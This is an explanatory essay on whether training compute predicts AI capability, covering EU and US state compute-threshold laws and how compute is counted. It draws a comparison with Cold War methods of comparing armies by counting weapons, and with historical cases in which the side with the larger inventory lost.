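# Whether compute and parameter counts can predict what AI systems can actually do

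## What do compute thresholds count, and where are they law?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, above which a legal duty or presumption applies to the model's developer. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The main legal thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act sets two thresholds, and California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. The earliest was in a US federal order that President Trump later revoked.

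Legislators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do and how much harm it could cause, which are much harder to write into a statute. Military analysts have relied on a similar proxy, comparing armies by adding up troops, tanks and aircraft. Critics called this bean counting because the totals left out doctrine, tactics and training. Counts of weapons may have misled those analysts, and whether a count of arithmetic steps misleads regulators in the same way depends on two separate questions. The first is whether compute predicts capability, and the second is whether it works as an inexpensive way to decide which models deserve a closer look. A number too crude to rank models by ability can still be good enough for regulators to choose where to start. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, recommends thresholds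 for the second purpose, as a trigger for further scrutiny.

### The arithmetic of training

A language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are set during training. The developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens, fragments about the size of a short word, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, a program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This first stage, pretraining, uses trillions of tokens and gives the model its general knowledge. All later training is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely.

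Inference is running the finished model. A single request takes far less computation than a training run, but a popular system answers so many that inference can exceed training by several orders of magnitude in total computation, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. None of the threshold laws counts the operations used to answer users.

FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works, like a car's speed. Training compute is a total, like the distance the car has covered, so a slow cluster of chips can reach the same total as a fast one by running longer.

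For most language models, two numbers are enough to estimate that total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four.

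The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula as one way for developers to estimate their compute, but only for large "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. For those, N has to be the number of parameters used per token, or the estimate will be far too high.

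Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is under both main legal lines, the EU's 10^25 and California's 10^26. Now take 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is at nearly four times the EU line and still well under California's.

Parameter count alone doesn't show which side of a legal compute threshold a model falls on, because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross 10^25 FLOP with no added parameters if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The European Commission gives several small models as examples. One with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters, less than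 a sixth as many, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens and took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1.7 times as much compute.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on processors with a peak of about 300 trillion operations per second. At half of that peak, the total is roughly 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the developer's best judgement puts the result within 30% of the true figure. Each operation counts the same, however many digits of precision it uses.

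### Two lines in Europe

The lower European threshold determines which models count as general-purpose AI. The AI Act defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a recital mentions models with at least a billion parameters. Developers cannot easily check their models against that definition, so the European Commission added an indicator based on compute and outputs. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The draft had proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the models below 10^23 in its list of examples were research projects by universities and non-profits, which the Act was not aimed at.

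A model's actual capabilities override the compute indicator. A speech-transcription system trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold but is not a general-purpose model, because it does only one narrow task. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly capable. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of these requirements, unless the model is in the higher category.

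That higher category is general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and its compute threshold is written into the Act itself. Article 51 presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission expects the developer to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. From then on, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. In an earlier Q&A, the Commission estimated that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros, based on 2024 figures from the research group Epoch AI.

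A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model, though above the threshold, does not match the most advanced ones. It must prove this with benchmark results, forecasts or details of the design. Safety measures do not count as evidence, because the European Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk and not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

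The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", a standard that changes as models advance, but the 10^25 threshold that stands for them is fixed until the Commission amends it. In April 2026 Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months, and that the Commission had made no commitment. The EU amended the AI Act in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for detecting bias and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office, but does not mention a new compute figure.

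The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026, as *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

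### One line in three American states

The United States set the world's first compute threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. No federal threshold has replaced it, though a disputed proposal would set one at 10^25. California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which contained a compute threshold, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

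Its successor, Senate Bill 53, did become law and took effect in January 2026. It keeps the order's figure of 10^26 and adds a revenue test. Any developer of a "frontier model", meaning one above the compute threshold, has some duties, and a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year has more.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text follows California's definition of a covered model. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a "large" developer with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York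 Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its one large addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core duties as otherwise substantially the same in all three states, so the Illinois text is a fair guide to how the tiers work.

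The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every frontier developer to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at imminent risk. They must not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, which the act defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

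From January 2027, a developer over the revenue line must also file a disclosure statement with the state. From January 2028, it must publish and follow a framework for finding and managing catastrophic risks, and pay for the audit. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

All three were law in October, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared them. As of December 2026, only California's is in effect.

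The states' threshold of 10^26 is ten times Europe's 10^25, so the 405-billion-parameter model above would be presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law but would not be a frontier model under California's. The thresholds also differ in legal effect. In Europe, exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that evidence can overturn. In the Illinois act, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model's performance does not affect whether it qualifies. The act only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold. A state law of this kind therefore depends much more than the European one on compute being a good proxy for capability.

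### What goes into the total

All of this assumes that two developers would count the same training run the same way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. The formula above also covers only that run if D is the number of pretraining tokens.

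The laws count more kinds of compute. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission tells developers to include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities" before release. This includes fine-tuning. It also includes generating synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, unless the data are publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must include the compute used to generate all 100. If the developer builds the new model from the parameters of older ones, the compute used to train the older models also counts.

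For the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. Compute used to generate synthetic data can therefore count towards the other European threshold but not this one.

Developers may leave out compute used for safety testing and for research that contributed only to staff knowledge. They may also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the "reward models" that grade answers during reinforcement learning, and of parent models used in distillation, which teaches a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model and then distils it into a small one. The compute used to generate any private text for the distillation counts toward the small model's total, but the 5 × 10^25 FLOP does not. The small model can therefore fall far below the threshold while keeping much of the large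 model's ability.

The Illinois definition is much shorter. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications", but doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. A developer close to 10^26 operations would have to decide for itself whether to include the compute used for those.

The European Commission also uses compute to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties. It treats the company as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use more compute than the whole systemic-risk threshold to modify it and still not become the provider of the modified model. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate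 it, the test becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just over a quarter of the figure in this example.

The Commission concedes that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". It chose a relative test because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would have affected large and small models unevenly. California's vetoed bill did use a fixed number. Under it, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. Both approaches assume that changing a model significantly takes a lot of compute.

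This allowance does not apply to the original developer. The Commission interprets everything the developer does to a model after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model, so compute from each round of the developer's post-training counts toward the total. A model pretrained with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would need another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under 60% of its pretraining compute, to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

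## How did military analysts compare armies by counting weapons?

Military analysts also had to decide what to include in their totals. During the Cold War they most often compared the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), an alliance of the United States, Canada and much of western Europe, with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance in eastern Europe. They wanted to know whether NATO could stop an invasion of West Germany without using nuclear weapons. Only a war could test that, but analysts could count each side's divisions and tanks.

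### Raw counts

*U.S. Ground Forces and the Conventional Balance in Europe* (Lussier, 1988), a study for the Congressional Budget Office, gave the Pentagon's figures for the whole continent. The Warsaw Pact had 230 divisions to NATO's 121, 52,000 tanks to 24,250, and 42,000 artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers to 18,350. Public argument relied heavily on numbers like these. For example, the Heritage Foundation's *Checking Soviet Armor's Threat to NATO* (1988) warned that the Soviet Union had more than twice as many tanks as all of NATO.

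The balance depended on which forces analysts counted. The Pentagon's figures left out France and Spain, although France alone could have sent 15 divisions. If analysts counted only active ground troops, added those two countries, and limited the Pact's total to forces bound for central Europe, NATO had slightly more soldiers, 2,385,000 to 2,292,000. Divisions also varied in size and equipment. An American heavy division had more than 16,000 soldiers and a Soviet tank division about 10,500, while some airborne divisions had no tanks.

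Treating all divisions as equal had already misled US planners once. Until the mid-1960s, according to *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* (1989), a review article on these methods, US intelligence assumed that Pact divisions were as strong as NATO ones. Analysts began to doubt this when they realised that the Pact had neither the money nor the people to support the 175 divisions on their lists. Two former Pentagon officials recalled that the error had led planners to presume NATO's position was hopeless and to neglect even inexpensive steps, such as properly supplying the forces it already had.

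### Weighted scores

In the early 1970s, the US Army tried to improve on raw weapon counts with a method called weapon effectiveness indices/weighted unit values, or WEI/WUV (pronounced "wee-wuv"). It works in three steps.

First, each weapon gets an index that compares it with a standard weapon of the same type, based on firepower, mobility and ability to survive an attack. The standard tank was the American M60A1, with an index of 1.00. The upgraded M60A3 scored 1.11 and the newer M1 scored 1.31. Second, each type of weapon gets a weight for its importance in battle, which the Army set by pooling the opinions of military experts. Third, the analyst multiplies each weapon's index by the weight for its type and adds up the results for the whole division. Dividing that sum by the score of a standard US armored division, 130,458, gives the division's value in armored division equivalents (ADEs).

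Lussier worked through an example division with 150 M60A3 tanks and 150 M1 tanks, whose indices add up to about 363. Tanks have a weight of 94, so they contribute 363 × 94 = 34,122 points.

| Type of weapon | Number | Sum of indices | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 300 | 363 | 94 | 34,122 |
| Antitank weapons | 690 | 344 | 73 | 25,112 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 228 | 228 | 71 | 16,188 |
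| Armoured personnel carriers | 500 | 500 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Rifles and machine guns | 2,295 | 2,522 | 4 | 10,088 |
| Artillery | 93 | 96 | 99 | 9,504 |
| Attack helicopters | 39 | 53 | 109 | 5,777 |
| Mortars | 95 | 94 | 55 | 5,170 |
| Air defence guns | 24 | 24 | 56 | 1,344 |
| **Total** | | | | **122,305** |

The division is therefore worth 122,305 / 130,458, or 0.94 ADEs. Its rifles and machine guns add more to the score than all its artillery. Another thousand rifles would add 4,000 points even if the division had nobody to fire them, because the score counts only weapons, and every extra weapon adds as much as the first.

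The weighting corrected some of the error in the raw counts. In central Europe, where analysts expected the main attack, the Pact could eventually bring 121 divisions against NATO's 72, an advantage of 1.7 to 1. Measured in ADEs, the advantage fell to 75 against 49, or about 1.5 to 1, because NATO's divisions were larger and generally had better weapons.

The scores still left out training, morale, leadership, aircraft and supply. Leaving out supply mattered a great deal because NATO assigned far more of its soldiers to maintenance, fuel and ammunition than the Pact did. One Pentagon study estimated that Pact units could keep up intense combat for only five or six days, while American units could continue indefinitely if stocks held out. Barry Posen, a political scientist, multiplied NATO's scores by 1.5 to allow for such differences. When Lussier tried an increase of that size, the ratio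 fell to roughly 1 to 1, so a single judgement about support could erase the Pact's whole advantage in weapons.

Timing and politics made an even larger difference. The Pact had fewer ADEs than NATO for the first 40 days if France fought, Poland and Czechoslovakia stayed out, and NATO mobilised at once. With the same indices and weights, the Pact's advantage briefly reached 3.7 to 1 if France stayed out, the Soviet allies joined in, and NATO took a week to react.

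The Defense Department adopted WEI/WUV widely, then gradually abandoned it because it was so subjective, according to The Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017). But the change may have been small, since *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* describes a classified successor that did not appear to differ much from WEI/WUV.

### Lanchester's square law

An ADE score treats an army with twice the weapons as twice as strong. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester argued in 1916 that in some kinds of fighting, doubling an army's numbers more than doubles its strength.

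Suppose a red force of R soldiers fights a blue force of B soldiers, and everyone can see and aim at the enemy. Each red soldier puts r blue soldiers out of action per hour, and each blue soldier puts b red soldiers out of action per hour. Then:

Blue's losses per hour = r × R

Red's losses per hour = b × B

The fight is even if both sides lose the same fraction of their force each hour, because the ratio between them then never changes and they run out together. Blue's fraction is rR/B and red's is bB/R, so an even fight requires:

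rR/B = bB/R

Multiplying both sides by B × R gives:

rR² = bB²

A force's strength is therefore its individual effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

Suppose 1,000 red soldiers fight 500 blue soldiers, and each red soldier puts 0.01 blue soldiers out of action per hour. In the first hour, blue loses 10 soldiers, or 2% of its force. To draw, blue must also remove 2% of red's force, or 20 soldiers, so each blue soldier must put 0.04 red soldiers out of action per hour, four times the red rate. A force half the size of its opponent must remove twice as many soldiers as it loses, with half as many people, so each of its soldiers must be four times as effective.

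If the two sides were equally effective, red would win easily. The difference between rR² and bB² stays constant during the fight, so when blue has lost all 500 of its soldiers, red still has √(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866 and has lost 134.

The square depends on aimed fire. When gunners shell an area they cannot see, they hit fewer people if fewer are there. Under that assumption, the fractions lost per hour are rR for blue and bB for red, and a force half the size needs only twice the effectiveness to draw. Real battles mix aimed and unaimed fire.

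An inventory supplies R and B but not the effectiveness figures, r and b, which depend on training and tactics as well as on the quality of the weapons.

### The argument over three to one

Even with an accurate force ratio, analysts needed a standard to compare it with. They usually used the 3:1 rule, which holds that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength at the point of attack to be confident of breaking through. Soviet writers called for four or five to one. According to The Dupuy Institute, the 3:1 rule appears to date from the American Civil War, but the institute's battle data are evidence against it.

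The 3:1 rule applies to one stretch of front, not a whole theatre of war. An attacker with a modest overall advantage can reach 3:1 in one place by thinning out its forces elsewhere. Lussier found that estimates of the overall advantage NATO could withstand ranged from 1.2 to 2.0. The ratio in the study's middle case was mostly between 1.5 and 1.7, so some experts' estimates implied that NATO would hold and others implied that it would break.

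The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that NATO would hold. According to Wikipedia's *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*, he thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the Pact would mobilise too slowly, and that built-up areas would help NATO halt an advance. Mearsheimer also used ADEs and the 3:1 rule, and The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) traces the long quarrel over them in the journal *International Security*.

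Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution presented nine battles in which the attacker broke through with an advantage of less than 3:1. Mearsheimer replied that some of the data were wrong and that Epstein had ignored surprise and the quality of the troops. After Mearsheimer adjusted the ratios with a formula by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, seven were above 3:1 and the other two were close to it. Epstein answered that the rule was too vague to test, because Mearsheimer had not made clear what counted as a breakthrough battle, whether reserves belonged in the ratio, or how to adjust a score for fighting skill.

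*Setting Conventional Force Requirements* agrees with Mearsheimer that the nine battles do not clearly refute the rule. But the adjustment that saved the rule used Dupuy's formula, which includes troop quality, tactics and surroundings, and an ADE score includes none of these. If the rule holds only after someone has judged how well each side fights, nobody can apply it from a list of weapons alone. Mearsheimer argued that Europe needed no adjustment because NATO and Pact troops were about equally skilled. That was also a judgement about training, and it was debatable because Soviet reservists generally had no refresher courses after their two years of service.

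Epstein wanted to replace fixed ratios with a "dynamic" model, which simulates a war day by day, starting each day with the previous day's survivors. Each side will accept only a certain rate of loss. When the defender's losses exceed its limit, it retreats, giving up ground to save soldiers. The attacker presses harder or eases off to stay near its own limit. Lussier used a modified version with limits of 7.5% a day for the attacker and 5% for the defender. When the attacker had a 2:1 advantage, it lost two units of strength for every one it destroyed. At 4:1, both sides lost equal amounts.

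Small differences in those exchange rates can change which side a model predicts will win. *Setting Conventional Force Requirements* gives an example in which an attacker always loses 1.4 units for each defending unit it destroys, and 5% of its force per day. If 1,400 units attack 1,000, then after a day 1,330 face 950, and the ratio is still 1.4 to 1. If 2,800 attack 1,000, the ratio rises from 2.8 to about 3.1 in two days and keeps rising. In such a model, the ratio rises if it starts above the exchange rate and falls if it starts below. An attack at 1.5 to 1 therefore succeeds if the exchange rate is 1.4 and fails if it is 1.6, and nobody knew the rate for a war in Germany nearly that accurately.

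The retreat rule is doubtful too. At Jitra in Malaya in December 1941, an Indian Army unit stopped a Japanese attack in the morning, withdrew at three in the afternoon, and was in rout by half past four. Epstein nevertheless used his equations to recommend force sizes to within a division or two, such as five American divisions for the Persian Gulf. Posen was more cautious. His *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (1984) called for a careful assessment before NATO chose what to buy, and the model it used required users to supply the rates of loss and advance themselves.

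In 1988 the historian Eliot Cohen, who had served as a military assistant in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, raised different objections to how Mearsheimer, Posen and others assessed the European balance. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, cites Cohen's article as a warning against relying too much on the size and position of forces, and for the view that military analysis makes no sense apart from politics.

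Cohen and Mearsheimer both looked beyond the raw weapon totals, but their assessments of NATO moved in opposite directions. Duck of Minerva's *David Adesnik vs. Realism* notes that Cohen thought NATO's position was worse than Mearsheimer did, and adds that history proved Mearsheimer right. Decades later, White (2017) still maintained in *Mearsheimer's Folly* that Mearsheimer had overstated what NATO could do. The war never happened, so neither view was tested.

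### What net assessment added

Andrew Marshall had seen the difficulty two decades earlier as an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) found very few adequate ways of making such estimates. Most attempts just tabulated troops and weapons, which Marshall called "an evasion of the problem", because a table doesn't show what one country's forces could do against another's. His example was the German victory over France and Britain in 1940, when the two sides were roughly equal in men and equipment.

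Marshall became the Pentagon's first director of net assessment in 1973 and stayed for more than four decades. Net assessment compares two competitors over the long term, and Skypek divides it into four parts. Analysts study trends in spending and weapons over many years. They study doctrine, meaning how each side intends to fight. They look for asymmetries, areas where one side has an advantage. They build scenarios, often played out as war games, to see how the balance might change over 20 or 25 years. Throughout, they use force counts as one kind of evidence among several.

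Supply in Europe shows why analysts should treat asymmetries separately. The Pact planned to replace worn-out divisions with fresh ones, so it needed many divisions with few mechanics. NATO planned to keep its divisions in the field and replace individual soldiers, so it needed fewer divisions with much more support. Counting divisions therefore makes the Pact look stronger. Lussier estimated that NATO could have formed 36 more heavy divisions from its existing soldiers by copying the Pact's structure. NATO would then have nearly matched the Pact in divisions, but it would have spent up to $240 billion and lost much of its ability to keep fighting.

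Marshall and his colleagues also tried to see the contest from the Soviet point of view. American analysts had expected the Soviet Union to build many weapons that could reach the United States. Soviet planners instead favoured shorter-range forces, and US intelligence struggled to understand why. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), James Schlesinger, a RAND colleague who later became defence secretary, concluded that the German invasion of 1941 had left Soviet planners preoccupied with another attack from western Europe. Analysts who assumed that Soviet planners had American priorities could misunderstand the purpose of Soviet missiles even if they counted them correctly.

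The same habit of mind helps with deterrence, which depends on how the opponent judges the military balance. Tank ratios leave out the risk of nuclear war. *The NATO Central Region and the Balance of Uncertainty* points out that Moscow could not weigh an attack on West Germany without also weighing this risk, which would rise as the attack succeeded.

Net assessment has its own drawbacks. It has no fixed procedure, and Skypek acknowledges that the assessor has wide freedom in choosing the questions and methods. Many assessments remain secret, and people learn to make them mostly by working with an experienced assessor, so an outsider who doubts a result has little to check.

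### Why analysts kept counting

Tank counts are easier to check than estimates of morale. Satellites could photograph tanks and barracks but not morale, and two analysts who disagreed about a total could compare their lists. The published scores were also easier to check because analysts could follow the method behind them. Lussier, for example, used the Army's published method to calculate indices for some newer weapons missing from its 1979 tables. Treaty negotiators also needed quantities that inspectors could verify.

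The factors that critics wanted to add were real, but nobody knew how to put numbers on them. "Is an American reservist worth 2.0 Soviet reservists or 1.5?" Lussier asked, and had no answer. Leaving skill out of the score amounts to assuming that both sides are equally skilled, which is probably wrong, but everyone could see the assumption and try a different one. Counts were also some evidence of strength, since the side with the larger forces has won most wars.

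Many of the analysts who counted weapons also acknowledged the method's limits. Lussier stated that the ratios could not show who would win, and used them to find the conditions under which NATO might be in trouble. The method did this fairly well. It showed that the American V Corps faced a ratio of no more than about 1.5 to 1 on almost every day, while a British or West German corps further north could face more than 3 to 1. The dynamic model also identified the north as the weak point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* proposes a similar use for training compute, which is to identify where to look more closely. The resemblance is only partial, because Lussier did the calculations under three sets of assumptions, while a legal threshold is a single cutoff.

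Bowers and Hiim (2026), writing for the US Army War College, argue that counting weapons fails to capture the present competition between the United States and China. China is rapidly expanding its navy and military budget, and the United States is not keeping pace in either. By those measures, China is racing and the United States is hardly responding, yet few observers would deny that the two are competing.

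Part of the explanation is that China is preparing mainly for a war over Taiwan and can concentrate its forces nearby, while the United States has to get into the region from outside and keep forces all over the world. They therefore buy different equipment for the same contest, and comparing ships with ships leaves out any other equipment one side buys to counter the other's ships. Much of their other capability is hard to count at all, because governments keep cyber and space capabilities secret and drone designs change quickly.

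Bowers and Hiim propose studying operational concepts, the documents in which armed forces set out how they mean to fight. Chinese concepts describe disabling an enemy's whole system of sensors, communications and weapons by striking its key points. American ones stress making decisions faster and spreading forces out so that they are harder to disable. The concepts show each side preparing for the other, which is evidence that the two are competing but not of which would win. Bowers and Hiim acknowledge that a war may not follow either side's concept. They want analysts to keep counting weapons as well, starting with each side's missile stocks.

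## How often has the side with fewer weapons won?

In wars since 1800 between very unequal opponents, the stronger side has won about 70% of the time. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft calculated that figure, measuring strength by population and number of soldiers. Others have used military budgets or the size of the economy. Data on these measures go back further than good records of equipment, so the statistics are better evidence about inventory counts in general than about tank counts in particular.

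### The statistical record

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, multiplied each state's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the result for the stronger side, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept only the wars in which that side still scored at least five times as much as its opponent. In 1965, for example, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in uniform, against North Vietnam's 19 million and 256,000:

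(194 million × 2.5 million ÷ 2) ÷ (19 million × 256,000) ≈ 50

Adding the allies who sent combat troops makes the ratio about 53 to 1. But multiplying population by soldiers makes gaps look bigger than they are. A state with 3.2 times as many people and soldiers as its opponent has a product about ten times as large, or five times after halving. A war could therefore enter the sample when one side had little more than three times as many soldiers as the other.

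Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, covers 200 such wars from 1800 to 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, but its record worsened steadily:

| Period | Wars | Won by the stronger side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

Someone who always bet on the stronger side would have done very well before 1850 and no better than a coin toss after 1950.

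These figures depend on how the wars were scored. In the 2001 article, Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. The total of 200 also includes two wars too recent for the table, Afghanistan in 2002 and Iraq in 2003. The overall 71.5% is only possible if both counted as wins for the stronger side, even though the Taliban retook the Afghan capital in 2021.

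Arreguín-Toft attributes the upsets to strategy. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect approach aims to destroy its will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or, when the stronger side uses it, attacks on civilians. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides took the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when their approaches differed. In Vietnam, American units were so successful in pitched battles that North Vietnam moved more of its effort into the guerrilla war, where American firepower killed many civilians and the advantage slowly shifted to the guerrillas.

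Wars between opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 for the rest. Arreguín-Toft thinks the stronger side loses because of this delay, as its public and leaders expected an easy victory and lose patience. Such wars also became more common, rising from 6% of the total before 1850 to 22% after 1950. But 22% is only eight wars out of 36, too few to explain why the stronger side failed to win about half the time. Arreguín-Toft also classified the strategies using histories of each war. If a strategy changed during the war, he used the one from the final phase, which nobody could have known when the war began.

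Wars between great powers are too rare to tell us much. In *The Poverty of Statistics*, Ludvík (2015) found nine in 160 years, and the side with the larger military budget won six of them. If coin tosses had decided these wars, that side would still have won at least six about a quarter of the time.

Battles give researchers far more cases than wars do, but counts of material resources predict the winner no better. *Measuring Military Might* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2010) reports that studies have found these resources no better than a coin toss at predicting who wins a battle. In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle reached the same conclusion about the standard measures of national capability. The best known, the Composite Index of National Capability, averages a state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers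 and military spending.

Michael Beckley, another political scientist, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such measures add up a country's gross resources without subtracting what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. China had one of the world's largest economies in the mid-nineteenth century and still lost two wars to the much smaller Britain. Beckley wanted to measure the net resources left after those costs, which he roughly approximated by multiplying a country's gross domestic product (GDP) by its GDP per person.

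Suppose two countries each produce $1 trillion a year, one with 20 million people and the other with 200 million. Their GDP is equal, but their GDP per person is $50,000 and $5,000, so the first country is ten times as strong on Beckley's measure. Over roughly two centuries of wars and disputes, this measure predicted the winner more often than GDP or the composite index did. In earlier work on 381 battles since 1900, summarised by The Wilson Quarterly, Beckley found that income per person was the best single predictor of the winner. Counting therefore has a poor record partly because of what was counted. Income per person probably reflects education, training and maintenance, which a list of weapons leaves out.

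### When the larger inventory lost

Andrew Marshall used Germany's defeat of France in 1940 to show the limits of counting. By the historian Karl-Heinz Frieser's count, Germany attacked with about 2,400 tanks and 7,400 artillery pieces, while France and its allies had about 4,200 tanks and 14,000 guns. Allied leaders expected slow trench fighting like that of 1914–18, and most German planners also expected a long war, but France signed an armistice after six weeks.

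Historians mostly explain Germany's defeat of France in 1940 by where the armies were and how they used their tanks. The best Allied units had moved north into Belgium to meet the attack they expected. The main German armoured force came through the Ardennes forest further south, crossed the river Meuse, and reached the Channel about a week later, cutting those units off. Germany had grouped its tanks into ten armoured divisions with good radio communications, while France had spread many of its tanks among the infantry. France had also sent its reserve, which might have closed the gap, towards the Netherlands.

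In June 1967, Israel had roughly 800 tanks and fewer than 300 combat aircraft. The Arab states facing it had about 2,500 tanks and more than 900 aircraft. US intelligence analysts knew these figures but told President Johnson in late May that Israel could defend itself on every front at once. They expected Israel to win quickly, and it won in six days.

Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground on the first morning of the 1967 war. Historians largely credit surprise and ground crews who could refuel and rearm a jet in minutes, which let each aircraft fly several missions a day. Part of Egypt's army was also away fighting in Yemen. This forecast is good evidence that analysts can sometimes judge, before a war starts, how well two armies will fight.

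In Afghanistan, the troop count was wrong. In July 2021 President Biden compared 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police with about 75,000 Taliban fighters, and called it highly unlikely that the Taliban would take over the whole country. They entered Kabul five weeks later. Many of the 300,000 were "ghost soldiers" who existed only on the payroll, and commanders pocketed their wages. The real soldiers had lost most of their American air support and the contractors who maintained their aircraft, and many units negotiated their own surrender.

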